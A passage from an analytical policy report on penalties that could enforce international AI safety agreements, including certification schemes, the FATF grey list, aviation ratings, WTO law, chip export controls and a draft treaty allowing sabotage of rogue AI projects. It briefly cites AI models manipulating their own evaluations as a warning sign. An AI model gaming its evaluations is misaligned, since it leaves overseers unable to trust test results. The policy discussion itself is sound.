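The organisation could also certify only countries that adopt the two bans. If Country A then exempted its leading developer from testing, it would lose its certificate, and its partners would have to close their markets to it under laws they had already passed. A partner that wanted to keep buying A's models would have to get the international rules changed or give up its own certificate.

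This reverses the usual problem of getting countries to join in sanctions. In the earlier invented example, each of ten partners would lose 10 by joining sanctions and could expect to gain only 5 from them, so none joined. Suppose that a partner that refuses now loses its certificate, and with it access to other certified markets worth 30. Joining still leaves it 5 worse off, but refusing would leave it 30 worse off, so it joins. If the largest markets left the system and the remaining access were worth only 4, it would lose less by refusing. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could cause this kind of collapse.

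Each country's regulator deals with that country's developers, so foreign officials have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. That eases the conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, but the organisation has to judge a regulator without seeing everything the regulator sees. The scheme also does not cover military AI.

The import ban covers any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. Like the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, it would be hard to enforce, except on models and the products that contain them.

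No government has taken up the plan. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and states to agree on the structure within six months. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November but didn't set that timetable. The UN's process in 2026 was a dialogue and did not negotiate binding rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* predicts that AI rules will grow out of narrow steps, such as reporting incidents within about 72 hours, as the rules for civil aviation did.

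### The Financial Action Task Force

The plan's model from finance is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations for governments now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its members include China, and nine regional bodies extend its reviews to most of the world.

Countries evaluate each other. About five experts from other countries study the laws of the country under review and usually visit for ten working days. They rate how well its laws match the 40 recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and decide its final wording.

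A country can fail in several ways, for instance by falling well short on 15 or more recommendations. It then typically has a year to fix the problems before the FATF names it publicly. There are two lists:

- The *grey list* names countries that have agreed to an action plan and are working on it under increased monitoring. This is *grey-listing*.
- The *black list* names high-risk countries that have not done enough. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

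Grey-listing carries no formal sanctions. The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers.

Banks react anyway, partly because they have to. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, explains that the European Union and the United Kingdom use the grey list when drawing up their own lists of high-risk countries, and that their laws require extra checks on business with those countries. These checks cost money, so a bank with few customers in a small country may find it cheaper to leave. Some banks also fear fines, or expect the country to end up on the black list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) adds that many banks rate countries with automated systems that typically change a rating only when the FATF publishes its list.

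### What grey-listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP on average when the FATF grey-lists a country. Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Inflows also depend on interest rates, growth, commodity prices and much else, so they started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a machine learning method, to select those that helped predict either inflows or grey-listing. They then compared actual inflows, from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it, with the inflows those variables predicted.

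The margin of error is wide, from 4.6 to 10.5 percent of GDP, because the sample included only 28 grey-listed countries. The estimate also depends on the period chosen, falling to 4.8 percent when counting only one quarter on either side of the listing. Several earlier studies found small effects or none.

Using data on 86 countries, Lagarda and Verastegui put the loss at only 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the published listing from the effect of what investors already knew about the country. They could not see money that moved to informal channels or cryptocurrencies, so the total loss may be smaller still. But they found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects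 lasting damage has more reason to avoid being listed, but less to gain from reforming once listed.

The damage is not inevitable. The FATF grey-listed Croatia in 2023, yet the country's economy and banks seemed relatively unharmed, and the rating agency S&P later raised its credit rating, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025). Nobody knows how Croatia would have done without the listing, and joining the euro in January 2023 probably reassured investors. Grey-listing may do little harm to rich countries with close ties to their neighbours, even though it drives banks away from poorer countries.

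Most countries need two to five years to get off the FATF grey list. Iceland and Malta took about a year, and Monaco was on it from June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026) to October 2026. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF warned Vietnam about slow reforms when it removed those four countries. Some countries return to the list, as Uganda did in 2020 after leaving in 2017.

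Critics complain that the burden of grey-listing falls mostly on poorer states. They have fewer officials to carry out the reforms, and their small financial centres matter less to global crime. In early 2025 more than half of the grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa. U4 cites research that links grey-listing to lower development aid. In October 2024 the FATF changed its procedures to give priority for review to rich countries and those with financial centres of more than $10 billion. It will now review the least developed countries only in rare cases of high risk, and give them more time. An AI body could likewise start with countries that have frontier developers or very large data centres.

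### Better laws, weaker enforcement

The lists seem to lead countries to change their laws. By June 2023 the FATF had publicly named 98 countries, and 72 of them had made the reforms needed to come off the list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

Enforcement has improved much less. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, countries' ratings for practical effectiveness are on average less than half as strong as their ratings for the law. The FATF reports in *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, that 69 percent of countries have major deficiencies in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing. Nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how much the reforms have reduced it. A country threatened with the loss of an AI certificate might likewise pass a model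 testing law within months and then leave its regulator without staff.

The FATF is also slow. A listing normally comes at least a year and a half after the evaluators' visit, and the current round of evaluations will last nearly six years. A member can nominate a country for review outside this schedule, but even that review would take too long to stop the secret breakouts in Gan's model. Peer evaluation works better against gradual neglect of safety rules, which may take years to matter.

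### Safety ratings in aviation

Aviation has a faster and more specific penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and publishes the results. It cannot ban anyone from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses foreign regulators against the same standards and gives each country one of two ratings.

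If the FAA downgrades a country, its airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection. They cannot add routes, and American airlines may not sell seats on the foreign carriers' flights as their own. These limits apply to all of the country's airlines, whatever their individual safety records, because the FAA is rating the country's regulator.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market while travel was recovering from the pandemic, and Delta had to stop selling seats on its partner Aeroméxico's flights under Delta flight numbers. The Mexican airlines had a strong interest in pressing their government to fix the problem. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023.

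Countries could adapt this penalty to AI by barring new models from a downgraded country while leaving older ones on sale. Hospitals and businesses would keep the software they already relied on, and the penalty would apply to the models that had benefited from weaker rules. Countries imposing the penalty would still lose the use of the new models.

Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft explain much of this drop, so it is weak evidence that the ratings improve safety. Aviation is also an easier case than AI, because a plane has to land at an airport that the sanctioning country controls, and governments do not expect to gain a decisive advantage over their rivals by neglecting airline safety.

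### Wagman's case for the financial model

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks banking is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, while private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Like AI developers, banks compete across borders, and a risk such as terrorist financing can spread through all of them. No bank can contain that risk alone, and one that is stricter than its rivals may lose business.

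The FATF dealt with this by giving duties to both governments and banks, without waiting decades for states to ratify a treaty. Wagman would begin AI rules in the same way, with a few risks that everyone already accepts. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would then assess companies and states by results, because detailed technical rules would be outdated within months. Those that complied would get market access and cooperation, and those that did not would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

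Days after Amodei's pacing essay, Wagman added a trigger in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). The two countries would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research on its own, models getting better at manipulating their evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that verification would be imperfect, and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

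Her comparison is more useful for showing how to supervise many private firms through their own governments than for explaining why anyone would obey, because the FATF's power comes largely from the dollar. Most international banks need accounts with American banks to make dollar payments, so they cannot ignore risks that American regulators take seriously. Buyers and sellers of AI models do not depend on a common system like this. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar also recommended the FATF as a model for AI, but thought its lists would not transfer easily. He wrote that governments might restrict a risky country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but that the G7 would first have to align its members' AI policies. Lawfare notes that the G7 has since moved from safety towards prosperity.

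Models that people can download would also be harder to shut out. A bank in a grey-listed country needs other banks to receive dollars, but once a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. Certified countries could still forbid their hospitals, banks and public bodies to use the model, and the developer would lose paying customers. But they could not keep it from criminals, and a developer that gave its models away for strategic reasons would have little revenue to lose.

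The countries with the leading AI developers would also have the most say over which countries are listed as failing the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on their proposed organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, because those states might otherwise stay out. The FATF's members decide by consensus, which makes it hard to list a powerful member. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but because of its other ratings the country did not meet the criteria for listing. China may also doubt that such a list would be neutral. Many in China see the American-led AI framework as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, according to China-US Focus.

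A list could still be useful against smaller countries that tried to attract developers and data centres with weak rules, as tax havens attract money. Those countries need foreign customers and chips, and they would have little influence over the list. But if the largest AI powers escaped it, the policy could be criticised as unfair, as the FATF's has been.

### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues conclude that their import and export bans would be compatible with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), at least at first sight. The bans would still need an exception, because they conflict with some basic rules. A WTO member must not treat a product from one member worse than a like product from another, or treat imports worse than its own goods. It also generally must not ban imports or limit their quantity. If France admitted a model from certified Japan and refused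 an equally safe one from uncertified Country A, it would discriminate by origin.

These rules were written for goods. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and a country's duty to open its market to foreign services depends partly on what it has promised for each sector. Lawyers still debate how far the rules for goods and the rules for services apply to AI.

One exception to WTO rules allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. Judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Preventing AI disasters would easily count as important. It would be harder to show that a ban contributed much if people could download the same model anyway. The measure also must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

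A dispute over shrimp shows how judges might treat certification. In 1996 the United States began refusing shrimp from any country it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim in 1998 but found the ban discriminatory. The United States had demanded essentially the same rules as its own, rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with a turtle-safe net, and negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked about as well as its own, and offered talks to the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

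An AI scheme would be legally safest if it followed that revision, accepting different national rules with similar results and inviting every country to apply. It might also have to let a careful developer in an uncertified country prove that its model was safe, which would be fairer but would reduce the pressure on that country's government. Using international standards would help too, since WTO law on technical regulations favours them over a country's own rules.

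Governments could instead rely on the national security exception, which lets a WTO member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. For most trade, the exception applies only in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A WTO panel decided in 2019 that judges may review whether such an emergency exists, and another panel rejected the American security defence of its steel tariffs in 2022. The United States insists that each country may decide for itself whether the exception applies. Because the Appellate Body no longer works, a country that lost such a case could block the ruling by appealing, so trade law would affect whether a ban is seen as legitimate more than whether it stays in place.

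### The EU's alternative

The EU AI Act applies the same conditions to an AI model whatever country it comes from. A developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt the developer from these duties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

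The two approaches give different results in several cases:

| Case | Country certification | EU product rules |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer in a country with no testing law | Its models stay out | It can sell if it meets the EU's duties |
| A careless developer in a country with a good regulator | Its models get in unless its own regulator acts | The Commission can fine it or withdraw the model |
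| A country that exempts its developers from testing | All its developers lose access | They still have to meet the EU's duties to sell there |
| An untested model that a company uses only internally | The country can lose its certificate for allowing it | The duties mostly do not apply |

Product rules are easier to defend in trade law because they treat everyone alike, and judges might regard them as a less restrictive alternative to banning a whole country's models. They also don't depend on a political decision to punish anyone. And they reduce the gain from weakening safety standards, because if A's developer has to evaluate its model for European customers anyway, an exemption at home saves it little. But the developer could release the model at home first and do the European work later, or give up the European market if being first mattered more.

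Only certification covers what developers do before a product goes on sale, including their internal use of untested models. The EU could get part of this benefit by recognising tests supervised by trusted foreign regulators, so that models from those countries could reach European customers without a second round of checks. If A then exempted its developers from testing, the EU would withdraw this recognition, and every new model from A would have to go through the European checks. A delay of a few months would be a much milder penalty than exclusion, but it would be easier for the EU to impose because European customers would still get the model eventually.

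## Could access to AI chips be withheld as a penalty?

Denying a country AI chips would make it harder for its developers to train models, including those for military or internal use. Barring its AI products from foreign markets would take customers away from its developers but would not affect models for those uses. Chips are a candidate for this kind of penalty because only a few companies in a few countries can supply them.

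### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip combines a processor with fast memory, and making either requires some of the most complex machines in the world. The figures below come from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) for chip design, Scher and colleagues for processors and lithography, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) for memory and other chipmaking machines.

| Step | Leading firms | Market position |
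|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia (United States) | More than 80 percent of the AI chip market |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 percent of the most advanced processors |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | About 85 percent for the two Korean firms, 15 percent for Micron |
| Building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
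| Building other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Foreign firms still make about three quarters of equipment sales in China |

Google also designs AI chips, mainly for its own data centres. It holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The United States has more control over this supply chain than the table shows. Chipmakers everywhere use American software and machines, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign goods made with them. A complete embargo would still need help from the other governments in the table, since they license and police the exports.

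China is the only other country with a substantial supply chain of its own. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors using an older generation of technology. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity to make more advanced processors is over 11 times SMIC's capacity to make its best ones.

### US controls on China since 2022

The US controls are the closest thing to a test of chip denial. American policy has changed direction several times:

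- *October 2022.* The Biden administration bans sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. It tightens the rules in October 2023 and December 2024 (ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*).
- *January 2025.* In its last days, the Biden administration issues the Diffusion rule, which would limit how many AI chips most countries can buy. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule.
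- *April to August 2025.* The Trump administration blocks sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, and then allows them in return for a share of the revenue.
- *December 2025.* President Trump says that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a much better chip. A month later, officials begin considering applications case by case instead of normally refusing them.
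- *November 2026.* A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries and formally repeals the Diffusion rule.

The last change followed a dispute within the administration. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was generally legal because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of also diverting chips to China. Megaspeed said it complied with all export laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four agencies had wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had not. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed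 executive.

The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule, and the Commerce Department published it on 16 November, as Trump left for a trip to Asia that included talks with Xi Jinping. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to obtain an American licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless an American company runs the data centre (AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). A week later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed.

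### What the controls have achieved

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

Some of China's share is smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range. Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, but trade records also suggest that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

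Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Rhodium Group thinks that China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 even on pessimistic assumptions, but that it may not have enough high-bandwidth memory to finish them.

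The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead in May. American firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, yet the gap between their models narrowed. Rhodium Group attributes this to better Chinese algorithms, smuggling, rented chips and *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

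Supporters argue that the controls preserved the American lead. Anthropic points out that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say the shortage of chips is a main constraint on their progress. It also notes that China was already heavily subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but Epoch AI's production estimates support the argument.

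Critics argue that China learned to do without American technology because of the controls. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time, but says they also led Chinese companies to make AI progress less dependent on large numbers of chips. The best evidence for the critics' view comes from makers of chipmaking machines. From mid-2024, sales by China's five largest such companies grew by 36 percent a year on average, while the five leading foreign companies' sales in China fell by 3 percent a year. YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker that the United States blacklisted in 2022, now reportedly buys more than half of its machines from Chinese suppliers.

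Both accounts can be right because they concern different periods. The controls have kept China short of AI chips for four years, but they have probably also brought forward the date when it can make its own. A government planning to withhold chips as a penalty should worry about the second effect, because each threat gives other countries a reason to prepare for the next one.

### Denial and conditional penalties

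Export controls can slow a rival's access to computing power. There is no evidence that they can persuade a government to keep its AI safety standards, because the United States has not used them for that purpose. It has used them for *denial*, which is meant to keep a rival weak whatever the rival does, rather than as a *conditional penalty*, which ends when the target complies.

American supporters of the controls openly describe their aim as denial. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate committee that the main question was how to keep China behind in chips "for as long as possible" (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says export controls and American industrial policy together aim to push China "back as far as possible". Neither aim includes a condition China could meet to have the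 controls lifted.

Suppose free access to foreign chips is worth 100 to a government, existing controls have reduced that value to 60, and the strictest controls would reduce it to 30. If the existing controls are permanent, the government would lose only 30 by defying a threat to tighten them. The 40 it has already lost gives it no reason to comply, because complying would not bring it back. If the country imposing the controls instead offers free access in return for compliance, and threatens the strictest controls otherwise, the difference between complying and refusing rises to 70.

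The size of the demand also matters. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) assesses the US controls using the political scientist William Norris's conditions for economic pressure. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough to accept. The essay argues that the controls failed the last condition because they effectively required China to accept American dominance indefinitely. A demand to keep testing frontier models would be far smaller, and China could meet it without giving up its ambitions.

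Denying chips to a rival may also improve safety, because a larger lead gives the leader more time to test its models. In Gan's model, an agreement also lasts longer when the follower has less computing power. Denial can therefore make restraint safer for the leader while giving the follower no reason to restrain itself. That problem grows as the follower learns to make its own chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives some idea of how much the United States could offer or withhold. It compares a policy of letting Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies with strict controls on sales, smuggling and rentals. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than China in 2030.

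| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms can rent American chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Assuming the American total is about the same in each case, strict controls would reduce Chinese firms' computing power by about 70 percent if domestic production grows slowly, but by only 40 percent if it grows quickly. A 40 percent loss is still serious, but the penalty would be considerably weaker by then, and China might already consider independence worth the loss.

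### Turning the controls into a conditional penalty

The United States would have to specify which safety standards it meant before it could use the existing controls to penalize weakening AI safety. The November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, and to five countries because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. A Chinese company that met every safety standard would still face the same restrictions.

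To use chips as a penalty, Washington would have to offer China some access that it was prepared to take away. The H200 sales could serve this purpose if Washington tied them to China's safety rules. Opponents of the sales think they would help China too much. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

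Cutting off chip sales is also a slow penalty, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country's computing power normally doubles every nine months. After nine months of a complete embargo, the country would have half as much as it would otherwise have had, but no less than when the embargo began. A government that already had enough chips for a breakout could finish it before the embargo made much difference.

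Rented chips are better suited to a conditional penalty, because the owner can cut off a customer within hours. The owner can also see roughly how much computing power each customer uses, which would help detect a forbidden training run. For the same reasons, a government that feared sanctions would not want its most important AI projects to depend on foreign data centres. The Chinese government already tries to do without American chips in order to promote its own, although Chinese AI companies still want them.

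China would also have to believe that compliance would restore its access, which is difficult while chip policy changes with trade talks and disputes between cabinet members. Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before high-level meetings with China, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect the next restriction to depend on tariffs, not AI safety. Congress is considering bills that would let it review licences for chip sales to China and press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines. Such laws could make the threat more credible, but they would make relief less credible unless they also specified when the president could lift the controls.

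Conditional access is easier to arrange with countries that make no AI chips. The Diffusion rule would have let a government roughly double its country's chip allowance by agreeing with the United States on export controls and technology security. Recent American trade deals also require partners to align with US export controls, which discourages them from buying Huawei's chips. Huawei has reportedly tried to sell small quantities of chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash.

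This is some evidence that the threat of losing American chips can deter a government. But the demand was easy to accept, because Huawei had few chips to sell and its main system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. A country that hoped to attract developers with weak safety rules would give up more by complying. It would still need the chips, though, so making access to them depend on keeping a testing law might work.

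### The draft agreement's enforcement articles

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes access to chips depend on joining and complying. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. The treaty would put pressure on other countries, and on members that cheated, in several steps:

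1. *Chip controls.* Members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. If necessary, they could also stop non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.
2. *Clarification.* A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
3. *Sanctions.* If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans against a non-party that is trying to build superintelligence.
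4. *Disruption.* As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of such a project may sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The member has to state publicly what would end the action, and stop once that condition is met.

In an emergency, members could go straight to disruption. A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still act against it after it left.

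Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so the treaty's members could not tolerate a country that refused to stop. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would start by withholding chips because the supply chain is narrow and a chip is useful for only a few years, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind. They would put the threat of force in writing because they believe clear consequences deter better, and because the text can then limit when members use force.

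In a separate post, MIRI adds incentives to join. Members would share computing power for beneficial uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. They would also ban imports of AI services from countries that don't join.

The plan depends on both the United States and China joining. Together with their allies, they could make it almost impossible for anyone else to obtain modern AI chips. China has its own chip industry and, if it stayed out, would have a strong reason to expand it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

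Chip controls would also weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a project that needed 27,000 chips would need only 1,000, which would be much easier to smuggle or hide. They propose restricting research on better algorithms as well. They admit that this is controversial, and it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

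The last step is the most dangerous. One member could decide for itself that the evidence was credible and attack, and the council would review the decision only afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind non-parties. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

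Scher and colleagues wrote these articles to stop superintelligence, and an attack would be far out of proportion to a missed test report. A more modest AI agreement could still borrow the steps that come before an attack. The short deadlines for an explanation would be especially useful, because they leave members more time to act. The rule on surrendering chips is less promising, because a government that leaves in order to race would probably keep its chips, and the members would again have to rely on sanctions or force.

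### Export controls on models

Governments can restrict access to finished models as well as to the chips that train them. The Diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers keep the weights secret. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that one aim of the rule was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and countries it trusted.

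The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which barred non-US citizens from two of its models, showed how quickly access to a model can be withdrawn. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut off foreign users almost at once, which is much faster than denying chips. As a penalty for weak safety standards, however, the order would have been poorly targeted, because it affected foreigners regardless of what their own governments required of AI developers.

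A more targeted order could suspend only customers in a country that had dropped its safety rules. It would do little to a country with its own frontier developers, and customers in a country without them might get around it through companies in third countries. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for distillation.

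Withholding chips cannot stop people from using a model once its developer has published the weights. A government can order the developer to take them down and forbid it to publish the next version, but it cannot delete the copies that others have already made. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. An embargo on chips would limit how many people in the target country could use the model at once, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Diffusion rule did not cover models with published weights. A control on such models would have to apply before publication, when perhaps only the developer and its government know what the model can do.

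## Who could penalise the United States or China?

AI safety standards matter most in the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI. They are also the hardest to punish, since both can block sanctions at the United Nations and do serious economic harm to any government that imposes its own.

### The veto in the Security Council

Only the UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions. Nine of its 15 members have to vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members may vote against. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each can veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter makes a country abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute that country is involved in, but this rule doesn't cover sanctions.

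The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, can recommend sanctions but cannot require countries to impose them. A snapback like the one in the Iran nuclear deal would avoid the veto, but it only works on sanctions that the Security Council has already adopted and then suspended. The Council has never adopted any against the United States or China, so each would first have to agree to a list of penalties against itself.

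### What countries may do without the Council

International law allows two kinds of pressure without the UN Security Council's approval. *Retorsion* is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as cutting aid or refusing to sell chips when no treaty requires the sale. A *countermeasure*, such as suspending a trade agreement, would normally be unlawful but is allowed because the other country broke its obligations first.

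The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules for countermeasures in 2001:

- The target must have broken an international obligation.
- The country responding must aim to make the target comply, and must stop once it does.
- It must first ask the target to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was.
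- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

In most cases, the first rule currently bars countermeasures against a country that weakens its AI safety standards. Neither the United States nor China has promised other countries that it will keep testing frontier models. If either stopped testing them, its partners could respond only with retorsion.

Proportionality leaves some room for judgment. When France stopped an American airline from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, the United States threatened to ban some French flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 arbitrators found this threat not clearly disproportionate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. A proportionate response to a skipped AI test would be harder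 to judge, because the skipped test may injure nobody for years and then contribute to a disaster.

It is unclear which states may legally penalise a country for weakening its AI safety standards. Weaker testing in one country puts people everywhere at risk without injuring any particular state. The UN's International Law Commission said that states not directly injured can demand compliance with certain shared obligations, but it left open whether they can also take countermeasures. Governments have sometimes acted as if they can. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports. In 2022, many countries that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves.

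An AI treaty could settle who may respond to a breach. The Commission treats every other party to a treaty as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. It gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party disarms only on condition that the others do. An agreement to pace AI development would work the same way. Negotiators could also state in the treaty that any member may respond to a breach, and list the permitted responses. That would give members a legal right to penalise the United States or China, though they might still be afraid to use it.

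### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

The United States has more economic power over China than any other country does. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want it to use that power to get a pacing agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to bring China into a mutual deal by threatening *throttling*, a restriction of flow that a government can apply by degrees. They previously put more weight on cooperation, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) urged both governments to back a single leading laboratory.

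If two countries slow down equally, the one that is ahead stays ahead. Suppose China values a deal that keeps it second at 70, and a race it might win at 100. It would refuse the deal. Restrictions on its AI development that reduced the race's value to 80 would not change that decision, but restrictions that reduced it to 60 would make the deal the better choice. If the United States offered better terms that raised the deal's value to 90, the weaker restrictions would be enough.

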